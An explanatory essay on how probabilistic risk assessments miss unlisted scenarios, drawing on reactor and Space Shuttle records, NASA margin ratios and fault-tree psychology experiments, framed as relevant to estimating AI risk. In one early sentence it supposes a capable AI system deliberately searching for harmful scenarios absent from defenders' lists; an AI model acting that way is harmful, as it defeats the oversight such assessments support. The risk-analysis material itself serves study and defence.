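# Attack scenarios missing from the list, and whether AI risk estimates can allow for them

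## What a scenario list is and what it leaves out

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how dangerous a system is. They list the scenarios that could lead to harm, estimate the probability and consequence of each, and add them up. The method became widely known through the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power plants, and engineers have since applied it to spacecraft and many other systems. People now use the same method for some estimates of the harm that artificial intelligence could do through misuse or its own misbehaviour.

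A total reached this way covers only the scenarios that somebody wrote down. The risk from all the others is the unlisted remainder. Nobody can calculate it in the ordinary way, because the events have not been described and so cannot be assigned probabilities, yet people who base a decision on the total usually assume that the remainder is small. That assumption is less reliable when the harm would be deliberate, because a human attacker or a capable AI system can search for scenarios that are not on the list.

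### How the total comes about

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from two engineering consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. Someone who asks about a risk, they argued, wants to know what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One answer to all of that is a triplet: a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

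R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

In a later talk, *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) added a small "c", for "complete", after the closing bracket, because an analyst wants all the possible scenarios, or at least all the important ones.

To find scenarios, analysts often draw an event tree. It starts from an initiating event, where things first depart from the plan, and branches according to what happens next. For example, a hypothetical nuclear plant loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years. A backup generator should then start, but one time in a hundred it fails. The crew then has a few hours to restore power before the reactor core melts, and one time in ten they don't restore it in time.

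| Branch | Frequency per year | Damage | Frequency × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator starts | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | none | $0 |
| Generator fails, crew restores power in time | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0009 | $1 million | $900 |
| Generator fails, crew is too late, core melts | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | $10 billion | $1,000,000 |

The expected damage is $1,000,900 a year, almost all of it from a branch that occurs once in ten thousand years. Kaplan and Garrick disliked such single figures because multiplying probability by damage can give a rare disaster the same value as a frequent nuisance. They preferred to plot a curve showing how likely each level of damage is. To see what a list omits, we need only follow the yearly frequency of a melted core.

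The one-in-a-hundred figure for the generator would normally come from a fault tree, which traces a failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Analysts keep splitting events this way until they reach parts they have data for.

The three frequencies in the table add up to 0.1, the frequency of the initiating event, so no branch has gone missing from the tree. That checks only the arithmetic. Suppose that once in two thousand years a river flood cuts the power line and drowns the generator as well, and that the crew can do nothing about it in time. Floods then melt the core 0.0005 times a year, five times the listed figure, and an analyst who took the generator's failure rate from routine tests would see no sign of it. In general:

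total risk = sum over the listed scenarios + unlisted remainder

For the invented plant that is 0.0001 + 0.0005 = 0.0006. The analyst reports 0.0001.

### Estimate, margin and bound

People who want to allow for the remainder can offer a figure for it in several senses, and it matters which one they mean.

An estimate is a judgement of how large the remainder probably is. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, show one way of getting there. They split the probability that a system fails, P_T, into a part from known causes, P_K, and a part from unknown causes, P_U. If the two kinds of cause are independent, then

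P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

If a PRA puts the chance of failure at 10 per cent, but we believe the total chance of failure from any cause (P_T) is 30 per cent, then the chance of failure from unknown causes is about 22 per cent. The estimate of P_T has to come from outside the model. For example, launch vehicles have historically not done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so it would be reasonable to doubt a claim that a new one will fail less than once in 500.

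How well this works depends largely on the record of similar systems. To reconcile the outside belief with the PRA result, Everett and Dezfuli also need a completeness factor, the share of the total risk that the analysis has found. In their worked example they assume that it averages 0.3, so a good part of what one wanted to learn is assumed at the start. They defend the reliance on prior belief by arguing that someone with no view of the total has no grounds for suspecting that anything is missing. That seems too strong, because an analyst who has had to add three scenarios in the past month has good reason to think the list is incomplete, and may still have no idea what the total is.

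A margin is a factor that raises the calculated risk to allow for omissions. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) worked on margins for systems whose accidents would be rare and grave, including space systems and reactors. Unless a margin is based on an estimate of the risk from omitted scenarios, it is a decision to be careful, and its size doesn't show how large that risk is. Tripling the calculated risk for the invented plant looks prudent but gives 0.0003, which is half the true figure.

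A bound is stronger than either. It is a figure that the remainder can be shown not to exceed, under stated assumptions. Suppose the core can melt only if the plant loses outside power, and suppose the figure of 0.1 a year counts every loss of power, whatever its cause. Losing power is then a necessary condition for a meltdown, so all the paths to one add up to at most 0.1 a year, including the flood, even if nobody thought of it. But 0.1 is a thousand times the listed figure, which is too high to be reassuring, and the bound fails if the core can melt with the power on, perhaps after a large pipe break.

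### What the nuclear regulator does about omissions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has had to decide how far to rely on incomplete risk assessments. Its guidance is NUREG-1855, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, currently in a revision by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017). They distinguish completeness uncertainty, which comes from contributors that a model leaves out, from uncertainty about the numbers that go into a model and uncertainty about which model is right. In *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) trace this division to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s.

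The omitted contributors may be known or unknown. For example, a plant may have no earthquake analysis, or none for when the reactor is shut down, and everyone involved knows this. Analysts also leave out the effects of ageing and poor organisation because they have not agreed on how to model them.

Drouin and colleagues allow analysts to use a bounding analysis instead of a full model for a known omission. The analyst must use both the worst credible outcome and an upper limit on how often it could happen. For a fire in a particular room, the analyst might assume that any fire there destroys all the equipment and that the sprinklers do nothing. If the resulting risk is still negligible, the item can stay out of the model. Under the guidance, each accident sequence dropped this way should contribute less than 1 per cent of the core-damage frequency for its hazard, and all the dropped sequences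 together less than 5 per cent.

The 5 per cent is a ceiling only on what the analysts considered and then set aside, not on everything the assessment omits. Even that ceiling holds only for the range of cases they considered. Drouin and colleagues give the example of an analysis of pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches across, which is not a bound if a smaller or larger break could be worse. They define a "credible" outcome as one that the relevant experts could believe on a sound technical basis, so the worst case in the analysis is limited by what those experts are willing to imagine.

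Drouin and colleagues say that bounding analysis works only for omissions that are known to exist, and they leave the unknown ones to other methods, such as safety margins. They also recommend monitoring, feedback and corrective action to catch surprises early. When NRC staff review an application for completeness, they examine its scope, its level of detail and its arguments for whatever it excludes. It is hard to see what else they could examine, but such a review would miss a flood scenario that nobody had thought of.

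### The catch-all category

Kaplan and Garrick had encountered the broadest form of the objection from critics of the Reactor Safety Study. The critics argued that there are infinitely many possible scenarios and any analysis can list only finitely many, so the trouble will come from a scenario that even a careful analysis leaves out.

They conceded that risk analysis has this limitation but denied that it counted against reactors, because any alternative would need a risk analysis with the same limitation. This is right only if the gaps in the analyses are of similar size. A technology with a century of accidents behind it probably has fewer surprises left than a new one.

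Kaplan and Garrick's more constructive reply was to make the list exhaustive by adding one more entry, s_N+1, defined as every scenario not otherwise on it. The vague worry about things nobody has thought of then becomes the question of what probability this entry should have. They thought it could be estimated from evidence, like any other probability, and that one piece of evidence is always available. No scenario of this kind has happened yet, or it would already be on the list under its own name. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the weight this fact deserves.

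We can calculate that weight. If unlisted accidents occur at a rate of f per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−fT). At a rate of 0.003 a year, 1,000 years of reactor operation would pass without one only 5 per cent of the time, so after such a record, rates much above 0.003 look implausible. But 0.003 is thirty times the invented plant's listed core-melt frequency. The record is little help in distinguishing between rates far below 0.003, so the estimate there depends almost entirely on what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose one analyst initially expects an average of one unlisted accident every thousand years and another expects one every million, each with an exponential distribution over possible rates. After the thousand clean years, the first expects one every two thousand years and the second's estimate has barely changed, so their estimates still differ by a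 factor of about 500.

The count of zero also doesn't measure how often surprises happen, because when one does, analysts name it and move it onto the list, which returns the catch-all category to zero. A better guide would be the number of entries that analysts added after the event, but the calculation leaves that number out. A record of nothing happening also can't show how much damage an unlisted accident would do, and the triplet needs that figure too.

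An "everything else" category makes the list logically complete, but analysts must estimate its probability mostly by judgement, and people tend to give such categories too little weight. The category does at least keep the omission visible in the table.

### Complete at one level, incomplete at another

In a sense, the list already included the flood. The third branch of the tree reads "generator fails, crew is too late, core melts", which covers a flood that disables the generator. But the number beside that branch did not account for floods.

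Every entry on a scenario list is a category. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of "pipe break", which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing slightly different damage. A list is easy to make complete if its categories are broad enough. *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2012) describes a method in which the analyst lists everything that has to go right and lets each item also stand for all the ways it could go wrong. The resulting list covers every possible failure without describing any specific one.

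Likewise, nothing can fall outside a list of threats to a company that consists of "cyber attack", "physical attack", "accident" and "other". But an analyst can't put a well-founded number on "cyber attack" from the words alone, so the analyst breaks it down into attack paths, the sequences of steps by which an intruder might reach a harmful result. An intruder might use a stolen password, a tampered software update or a visiting contractor's laptop to get into the office network and, from there, the controls of a machine. This list of paths is certainly incomplete, so if the analyst adds up the numbers for these three and writes the sum next to "cyber attack", the sum leaves out some of the attacks that the label covers.

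The alternative is to estimate the overall risk directly, from the yearly count of successful attacks on similar companies. That count includes attacks by paths the analyst has never heard of. This method requires a long enough record and a future that resembles it.

Specialists also don't agree on what a complete list would look like. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick observed in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2001) that different methods of finding scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem. Tosoni, Salo and Zio found no consensus on how to interpret comprehensiveness in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (2018). Someone who claims that a scenario list is complete therefore needs to say at what level of description it is complete, and whether the probabilities come from that level or a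 finer one.

### Failures and attackers

Most of this theory developed around equipment. A pump fails at the same rate whether or not an analyst has listed the way it fails. The risk from unlisted failures may be large, but dealing with the listed ones does not increase it.

When defenders block the attacks on their list, an attacker can switch to one they missed. Suppose a system has five equally easy ways in, and its defenders have found and closed four. This would stop four fifths of intruders if each picked one way at random and gave up when it failed, but an intruder who keeps trying will find the one still open. Closing the four also makes the attack slower and more expensive, perhaps enough to put some people off, but all of the remaining risk now lies outside the defenders' list, up from a fifth before.

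Sabotage also undermines the event tree's arithmetic. The calculation for the invented plant multiplied small probabilities to get a frequency of 0.0001, assuming that the power line and the generator fail by chance and seldom on the same night. A saboteur can cut the line on a night when the generator is down for maintenance. That scenario is on the list, but the probability calculated for it no longer applies. Everett and Dezfuli's assumption that known and unknown causes are independent fails for a similar reason, since closing the known paths leads an attacker to look for others.

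A clean record is also weaker evidence about attacks than about equipment failures. A thousand years without a pump failure help predict the next year, provided that conditions stay the same. The same record for an attack path may show only that nobody has found it yet, and whoever finds it can use it again the next day or sell it.

Analysts can look for missing scenarios by thinking like an attacker. Kaplan recommended a technique from TRIZ, a Russian theory of inventive problem solving, in which the analyst asks "If I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?" instead of asking what can go wrong. Red teams, which are groups assigned to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, work this way. A red team will usually add scenarios to the list, but how many it misses depends on how its effort and ingenuity compare with the attacker's, and either side may now have AI systems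 to help it search.

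## Reactors and the Space Shuttle: how large the unlisted risk turned out to be

Nuclear reactors and large rockets have been in use long enough that we can compare the risks analysts calculated with the accidents that followed. Benjamin and colleagues, funded by NASA, made this comparison to find the ratio of actual to calculated risk, so that margins could be based on a track record. If the ratio is 5, an analyst who calculated a risk of 1 per cent should have said 5 per cent.

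The missing 4 points can come from unknown risks, which nobody had thought of, or from underappreciated risks, which engineers had thought of but rated too low. Benjamin and colleagues count the two together. That suits someone deciding whether to launch, because the crew is in equal danger either way. But only the unknown risks were missing from the list, so a ratio of 5 doesn't mean that four fifths of the risk was unlisted.

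### Core melts since 1975

About 60 people worked for three years on the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. American reactors of the types they studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and no core had melted. The team therefore used event trees and fault trees to estimate the frequency of core melts, and arrived at one in 20,000 reactor-years.

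Earlier estimates had even less evidence to support them. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts in 1957 and estimated the probability of the worst kind of accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact number. Rasmussen's team had a method, but the NRC concedes in its own history of the episode that the team presented its low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review. According to the *TMI-2 Reports Summary*, the reviewers found shortcomings but still considered event trees and fault trees the best available tool, given adequate data.

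Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents up to the end of 2012: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. By then the world's reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, so the rate was about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the prediction.

Three accidents are too few to give a precise rate. If accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of three is compatible (at the 95 per cent level) with an expected number from 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing by 15,080 gives a range from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, which just includes the prediction of 1 in 20,000. At the predicted rate we would expect 0.75 accidents over the period, and three or more would happen about 4 per cent of the time. So the ratio of 4 could be as low as 0.8 or as high as 12.

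Data from the years since fit the prediction better. The Primer Desk, an online explainer, counts 20,163 reactor-years to the end of 2024. The German nuclear safety organisation GRS reports that 415 reactors are now in operation, which would bring the total to roughly 20,900 by October 2026. With the number of accidents still at three, the rate is about 1 in 7,000 reactor-years, with a range from 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 2,400, and the ratio falls to about 3.

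The observed rate also depends on what one counts. Benjamin and colleagues treat Fukushima as one accident because a single event started it, but three reactors melted down there, and the prediction was a rate per reactor. Counting reactors gives five melts, or about 1 in 4,200. The Poisson range does not apply to that figure, because one tsunami caused three of the five. On the other hand, Rasmussen's team considered only the pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors then in use in the United States. Chernobyl was a different type of reactor, designed in the Soviet Union, and it seems harsh to count it against an estimate that was never meant to cover it.

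The causes are more informative than the ratio. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk, and they acknowledge that others would call it underappreciated. At Three Mile Island, the control room's instruments did not show the operators clearly enough what was happening in the reactor. Rasmussen's team had estimated the chance that a core would not receive emergency cooling water, but had not included poor instrumentation as a cause. The category was on the list, but its estimated probability was too low, as with the flood at the invented plant. At Chernobyl, the operators' actions made things worse, and analysts at the time did not model such errors.

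On this classification, known causes have melted a core once in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction of one in 20,000. But a single accident is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 2,700, so it is too little evidence to conclude that the analysts were right about everything they listed and that the whole excess came from what they left out.

Benjamin and colleagues also suggest that the ratio was higher at first. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the prediction. The researchers therefore put the ratio at the time of the study between 4 and 10. The upper figure deserves less weight, because a period chosen to end soon after an accident will always show a high rate.

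### The Shuttle estimates

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, a rate of 1 in 68. Analysts had estimated the risk repeatedly:

| Date of estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | Failure records of earlier rockets |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | PRA of limited scope |
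| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar PRA, with the parts of the vehicle not integrated |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full PRA, after both accidents |
| 2011, for the first flight | 1 in 12 | Full PRA, applied in hindsight |

The most optimistic of these came from the J. H. Wiggins Company, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) explains how. The company's analyst noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically once in every 34 to 59 launches. The committee overseeing the contract decided that the Shuttle's boosters were more reliable, and chose a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for each, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. A team that reviewed the work in 1983 objected that nothing quantitative supported those numbers, and concluded from the launch record that a booster would fail about once in a hundred flights. NASA's 1985 safety analysis put the chance of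 a fracture in the booster's case or joints at 1 in 100,000. In January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, hot gas leaked from a booster joint and led to the destruction of Challenger.

In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), Hamlin, a NASA engineer, estimated the same risks retrospectively by applying the latest PRA to the Shuttle as it stood at earlier dates. That PRA included what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights and both accidents. It put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. Compared with that, the committee's figures were too low by a factor of between 80 and 800. The 1983 estimators had counted failures of similar rockets instead of adding up scenarios. They did not know which part would fail, but their estimate was off by a factor of about 3.

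The 1 in 12 figure also comes from a model, and was calculated with hindsight. If it is right, the Shuttle had about a 12 per cent chance of getting through its first 24 flights without a loss, so NASA was moderately lucky that it did. Benjamin and colleagues think such successes made people overconfident, which helps to explain why NASA underrated dangers it already knew about.

Both Shuttle accidents came from dangers NASA knew about. Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold. Before Columbia broke up in 2003, they knew that foam falling from the external fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but nobody had properly validated the models of what foam would do to the front of the wing. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, add that the mechanisms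 behind both losses had appeared as anomalies on earlier flights. Benjamin and colleagues therefore class both dangers as underappreciated. They believe the designers had found most of the unknown risks before the first flight, because much of the technology was mature and NASA had tested the new parts extensively.

Benjamin and colleagues compared the actual risk with the risk a careful PRA would have given if neither accident had happened. To estimate the PRA figure, they took Hamlin's model and replaced the probabilities of the scenarios that had destroyed the two vehicles with the much lower values that analysts assign today. Just before the 25th flight, the actual risk came out at about 5 times the PRA figure. Before the 87th flight, when NASA had redesigned the booster joints but not solved the foam problem, it was about 3 times.

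These factors could be too high or too low. Today's values describe repaired hardware, and an analyst in 1985 who had studied the record of damaged O-rings might well have picked higher ones, which would make the ratio smaller. The ratio could also be too small, because a serious flaw that nobody noticed and that never caused an accident would be missing from Hamlin's model, and so from both sides of the ratio. In any case, a factor of 5 that comes from two known dangers is evidence about bad estimates of listed scenarios, and only very weak evidence about how much risk was unlisted.

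### From a ratio to a margin

NASA routinely requires reserves for cost, schedule and mass, but it had no such requirement for calculated risk, and its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel objected to this in 2014. Benjamin and colleagues propose a way to set one. They start from a safety threshold, the highest total risk that the agency will tolerate when a system first goes into use. Part of that total has to be kept free for unknown and underappreciated risks, and the calculated risk must fit into the rest. If the margin ratio is the size of the free part divided by the calculated risk, then

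highest acceptable calculated risk = threshold / (1 + margin ratio)

*A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) reports that NASA required commercial crew vehicles to have at most a 1 in 200 chance of losing the crew over a 210-day mission. Suppose the PRA for a new spacecraft gives a risk of 1 in 300, which taken at face value meets the requirement. If its developers worked under conditions like those of the early Shuttle, the margin ratio is about 4, so the estimated total risk is five times the calculated risk, or 1 in 60, which is far above the limit. To pass, the spacecraft would need a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 or less.

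| Margin ratio | Conditions, in brief | Basis | Highest calculated risk under a 1 in 200 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk levelled off | All four launchers after 125 flights | 1 in 200 |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, no significantly new technology | Delta, first 75 flights | 1 in 400 |
| About 2 | New technology and moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule on a par with safety | Atlas, first 75 flights | 1 in 600 |
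| About 4 | As for 2, but under significant time pressure | Shuttle, first 75 flights | 1 in 1,000 |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, technology far beyond the builders' experience | Soyuz and Molniya, first 75 flights | 1 in 2,000 |

Some of the conditions concern design. Complicated connections between subsystems let a fault in one spread to another in ways nobody planned for, and engineers who scale up an old design may go beyond the range they understand. Others concern the organisation. Managers who don't consult the people below them may never hear of a problem, and a project with many suppliers needs someone to check that their work fits together. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, for example, because one team used metric units and another used imperial ones. Benjamin and colleagues consider pressure from over-optimistic schedules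 and budgets especially important.

Each row of the table rests mainly on one launcher or family of launchers, and Benjamin and colleagues do not test the table on a system that was not used to make it. Only the Shuttle row compares actual risk with a PRA. The older rockets had no suitable PRA, so the known share of their early risk has to be inferred from the failure record. Even the early failure rate depends on how it is measured. Atlas, for example, had ten failures in its first 19 flights, which Benjamin and colleagues take as an initial rate of 53 per cent, but other methods have given quite different answers. The evidence is firmer that early flights fail more often in general. Among the launch systems they tabulate, 28 per cent of the first five flights failed, compared with about 7 per cent of all flights up to 1999.

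A margin that multiplies the calculated risk also shrinks when an analyst forgets a scenario, because the omission lowers the calculated risk. The least complete analysis therefore gets the smallest allowance for incompleteness. To guard against this, Benjamin and colleagues restrict their table to full-scope assessments whose results agree with experience of similar systems, which helps when such systems exist.

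Benjamin and colleagues treat the unlisted risk as a multiple of the known risk because most safety fixes are general. After Columbia, astronauts began to photograph the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, which also protected them against damage from tiny meteoroids and debris. Better control-room instruments after Three Mile Island help in many kinds of accident. Where fixes work like this, reducing the known risks also reduces the unlisted ones. Benjamin and colleagues say the argument fails if people fix only the specific events in a known scenario.

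### Why the risk fell with experience

Benjamin and colleagues fitted the early part of each launcher's record with a curve of the form

P(n) = P₀ e^(−0.018n)

where n is the number of flights and P₀ the initial chance of loss. P₀ ranged from 0.13 for the Shuttle to 0.72 for Soyuz and Molniya, but the same rate of decline fitted all four. A quantity that falls by 1.8 per cent per flight halves in about 39 flights. They attribute this to a policy that all the programmes shared, which was to remove the cause of each failure as soon as it showed itself.

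An invented rocket with twelve hidden flaws shows how this works. One flaw destroys the rocket on 10 per cent of flights, another on 2 per cent, and ten more on 0.1 per cent each, for a total of roughly 13 per cent. Whenever a flaw causes a loss, engineers find it and remove it. After 40 flights, the worst flaw has almost certainly caused a loss and been removed, and the chance that the 2 per cent flaw has too is a little over half. Most of the ten rare flaws are still there. The expected risk on the next flight is now about 2 per cent, some 85 per cent lower than at the start. From then on progress is slow, because nearly half of the remaining risk comes from flaws that each destroy the rocket only once in a thousand flights.

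Real programmes improve less smoothly. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps, with no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. According to Benjamin and colleagues' account of the figures, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 per cent. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the tank, more foam came off, and the total risk rose by about 80 per cent. The changes after Columbia cut it by about 35 per cent. Youngblood and Dezfuli argue that any modification can introduce a new way to fail, and that nothing guarantees the unknown risks will ever become small compared with the calculated ones. They regard a PRA result as a rough upper limit on how reliable the system may become once it has matured.

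Estimates of how far the risk keeps falling depend on the curve used. Everett and Dezfuli used a power law, in which the chance of failure on flight T is αT^(−β), and estimated β at 0.41 for the Shuttle. On that curve, the risk halves by about the fifth flight, but it doesn't halve again until the 29th, or a third time until the 159th. By flight 1,000, about 6 per cent of the initial risk would remain, whereas the exponential curve would leave practically none. Benjamin and colleagues fitted the exponential only to the early flights, so extending it to flight 1,000 isn't justified, but any claim that the unknown risks have gone requires some assumption about later flights.

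We learn less from successes than from failures. SpaceX's Falcon 9 broke up on its 19th flight after 18 successes, probably because a strut certified to hold 10,000 pounds gave way at about 2,000. SpaceX stopped using that strut and decided to pull-test each replacement. Everett and Dezfuli then put the expected reliability of the next flight at 93.8 per cent. They calculated that, even if every flight succeeded, their estimate would not reach the 99.3 per cent needed to meet NASA's limit for the ascent until flight 129.

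### An opponent who looks for what is left

Now suppose that a saboteur can study the invented rocket's design. The 40 flights cut the risk of an accident by 85 per cent, but they removed only about two of the twelve flaws, because flights tend to expose the flaws that come up often. About ten remain for the saboteur to use. A flaw that causes an accident once in a thousand flights works just as well for him as a common one if he can trigger it deliberately.

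An attacker can also keep defenders from learning about a weakness before he exploits it. Mechanical faults often give warnings, as O-ring erosion and foam strikes did on earlier Shuttle flights, but an attacker can test his method on a copy of the system and leave no anomaly for anyone to investigate.

Experience still helps against attackers. Many of them are clumsy or impatient, and each attack that defenders detect shows them something to repair. Red teams make the search for flaws less dependent on chance. Some repairs are general. If a company removes a feature that attackers have abused, it closes every path through that feature, including paths nobody had found. A patch against one particular attack is a narrow fix, and Benjamin and colleagues say their ratio does not hold for narrow fixes.

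So the margin table depends on a rate of decline that does not carry over to attacks. The table allows a margin of zero after 125 flights if the risk has levelled off, but a record with few attacks cannot establish that it has. Software that is rebuilt every few months may also never accumulate the equivalent of 125 flights. The qualitative part of the table is more likely to hold, since hurried developers working with unfamiliar technology will probably leave more for an attacker to find, but we cannot learn from the history of rockets whether the right multiple is 2 or 200.

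Multiplying the calculated risk by a fixed ratio can even shrink the margin for unlisted attacks when the risk from them is growing. Suppose a company calculates a 1 per cent chance of a successful attack in the coming year and uses a margin ratio of 4, which adds a margin of 4 per cent and brings the estimated total to 5 per cent. It then blocks nine tenths of the listed risk with specific patches. The calculated risk drops to 0.1 per cent, the margin to 0.4 per cent and the estimated total to 0.5 per cent. If most of the attackers move to paths that are not on the list, the real risk has hardly changed, and the company still needs the larger margin.

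## The car that will not start: an experiment on judging what a list omits

If there is no long record to base a margin on, an analyst can ask experts how much of the risk lies outside the list and use their answer as the figure for the catch-all category. Psychologists have studied how people make such estimates, and their best-known experiments are about a car that will not start.

### Removing branches from the diagram

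In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "All Other Problems". According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), participants had to think of 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and say how many of the delays each branch caused. The instructions warned them that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

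The 93 college students who saw the full tree attributed an average of 7.8 delays in 100 to the catch-all. Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The first group had attributed 39.0 delays to those three branches, so the second group should have attributed 39.0 + 7.8 = 46.8 to the catch-all, but they attributed only 14.0. A further 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The psychologists also tested professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

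| Participants | Branches removed | Catch-all, full tree | Catch-all, pruned tree | Consistent answer | Answer if people forgot the removed branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 | 12.8 |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 22.7 | 61.1 | 16.7 |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 21.5 | 44.1 | 9.7 |

We can work out the last column from the full-tree averages by assuming that people forget the removed branches and scale up the rest until they add to 100. This raises the number for the catch-all even if people haven't thought about the omissions. For the students in the first row, scaling alone would raise it from 7.8 to 12.8, and their actual answer was only slightly higher. They also kept the remaining branches in almost the same proportions as in the full tree, with the battery rising from 26.4 to 43.2 and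 the fuel system from 19.3 to 30.9.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics' answer was more than twice what it would have been if they had forgotten everything that was missing, so they probably did recall some of it. But they still gave the catch-all less than half of what it should have had. The groups were also small, with only 13 mechanics in the full-tree group and 16 in the other.

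The "consistent" answers come from other people's judgements, not from a count of real breakdowns. We can therefore conclude from the experiment that people's answers depend on the diagram, but not which answers were closest to the truth. The 7.8 that students gave with the full tree may be too low, since that tree also left things out.

The psychologists found the same effect in a second study, where people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. So an omission can make an expert underestimate both the total chance of failure and the catch-all's share of it.

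### Why the missing causes get too little weight

The psychologists' explanation was that people tend not to think of what they aren't shown. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples of it, a habit known as the availability heuristic. A diagram that names the battery makes people think of flat batteries, but "all other problems" brings very few examples to mind. Slovic and colleagues cite earlier research in which people living on flood plains struggled to imagine floods that had never happened and tended to treat recent floods as the worst to expect.

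Ambiguity and credibility are other possible explanations. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tried to distinguish them from availability. They varied how believable the cover story was, and separately observed which causes people could come up with.

Ambiguity about where the named branches end could explain a low estimate for the catch-all. Someone who sees no ignition branch might count a bad spark plug under "other engine problems", which would lower the catch-all even though no risk had been forgotten. The students' averages show little sign of this, because the engine branch grew slightly less, in proportion, than the battery and fuel branches. The mechanics' averages are harder to interpret. Their figure for the fuel system more than doubled, from 9.6 to 22.9, while the battery rose only from 41.0 to 48.3. Perhaps they moved some problems into the fuel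 branch, or perhaps the groups were too small to give stable averages.

Credibility matters if people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes of the problem. That trust is normally sensible, but it was misplaced in the experiment because the psychologists had deliberately removed some of the main causes.

An analyst would want to know which explanation is right, because each suggests a different remedy. Clearer definitions would help if the cause is ambiguity, and saying plainly that the list is incomplete would help if the cause is credibility. The original instructions already included a mild statement of that kind, but it didn't prevent the effect.

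### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed a more general explanation in *Support Theory*. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, "death from an accident" covers the same deaths as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people tend to judge the longer description more likely.

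In the theory, each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out the components of a description generally increases its support, so people judge A more likely when its components are spelled out and less likely when B's are. When A is a catch-all category, B is the list of scenarios. The more fully an analyst describes those scenarios, the less likely "everything else" will seem, even if nothing has changed in the world.

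We can use the formula to estimate how much weight the removed branches kept in the car experiment. Suppose that each named branch has support equal to its share in the full tree, and that a removed branch keeps only a fraction w of its support once it disappears into the catch-all. For the mechanics, the battery, fuel and engine branches had a combined support of 55.7, the original catch-all had 6.0 and the removed branches had 38.1. Their pruned-tree answer of 21.5 per cent then requires

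(6.0 + 38.1w) / (55.7 + 6.0 + 38.1w) = 0.215

which gives w ≈ 0.24. For the students who saw the same pruned tree, w comes out at about 0.02. These are rough figures from group averages, but they suggest that a cause lost about three quarters of its weight with the mechanics, and nearly all of it with the students, when its name disappeared from the page.

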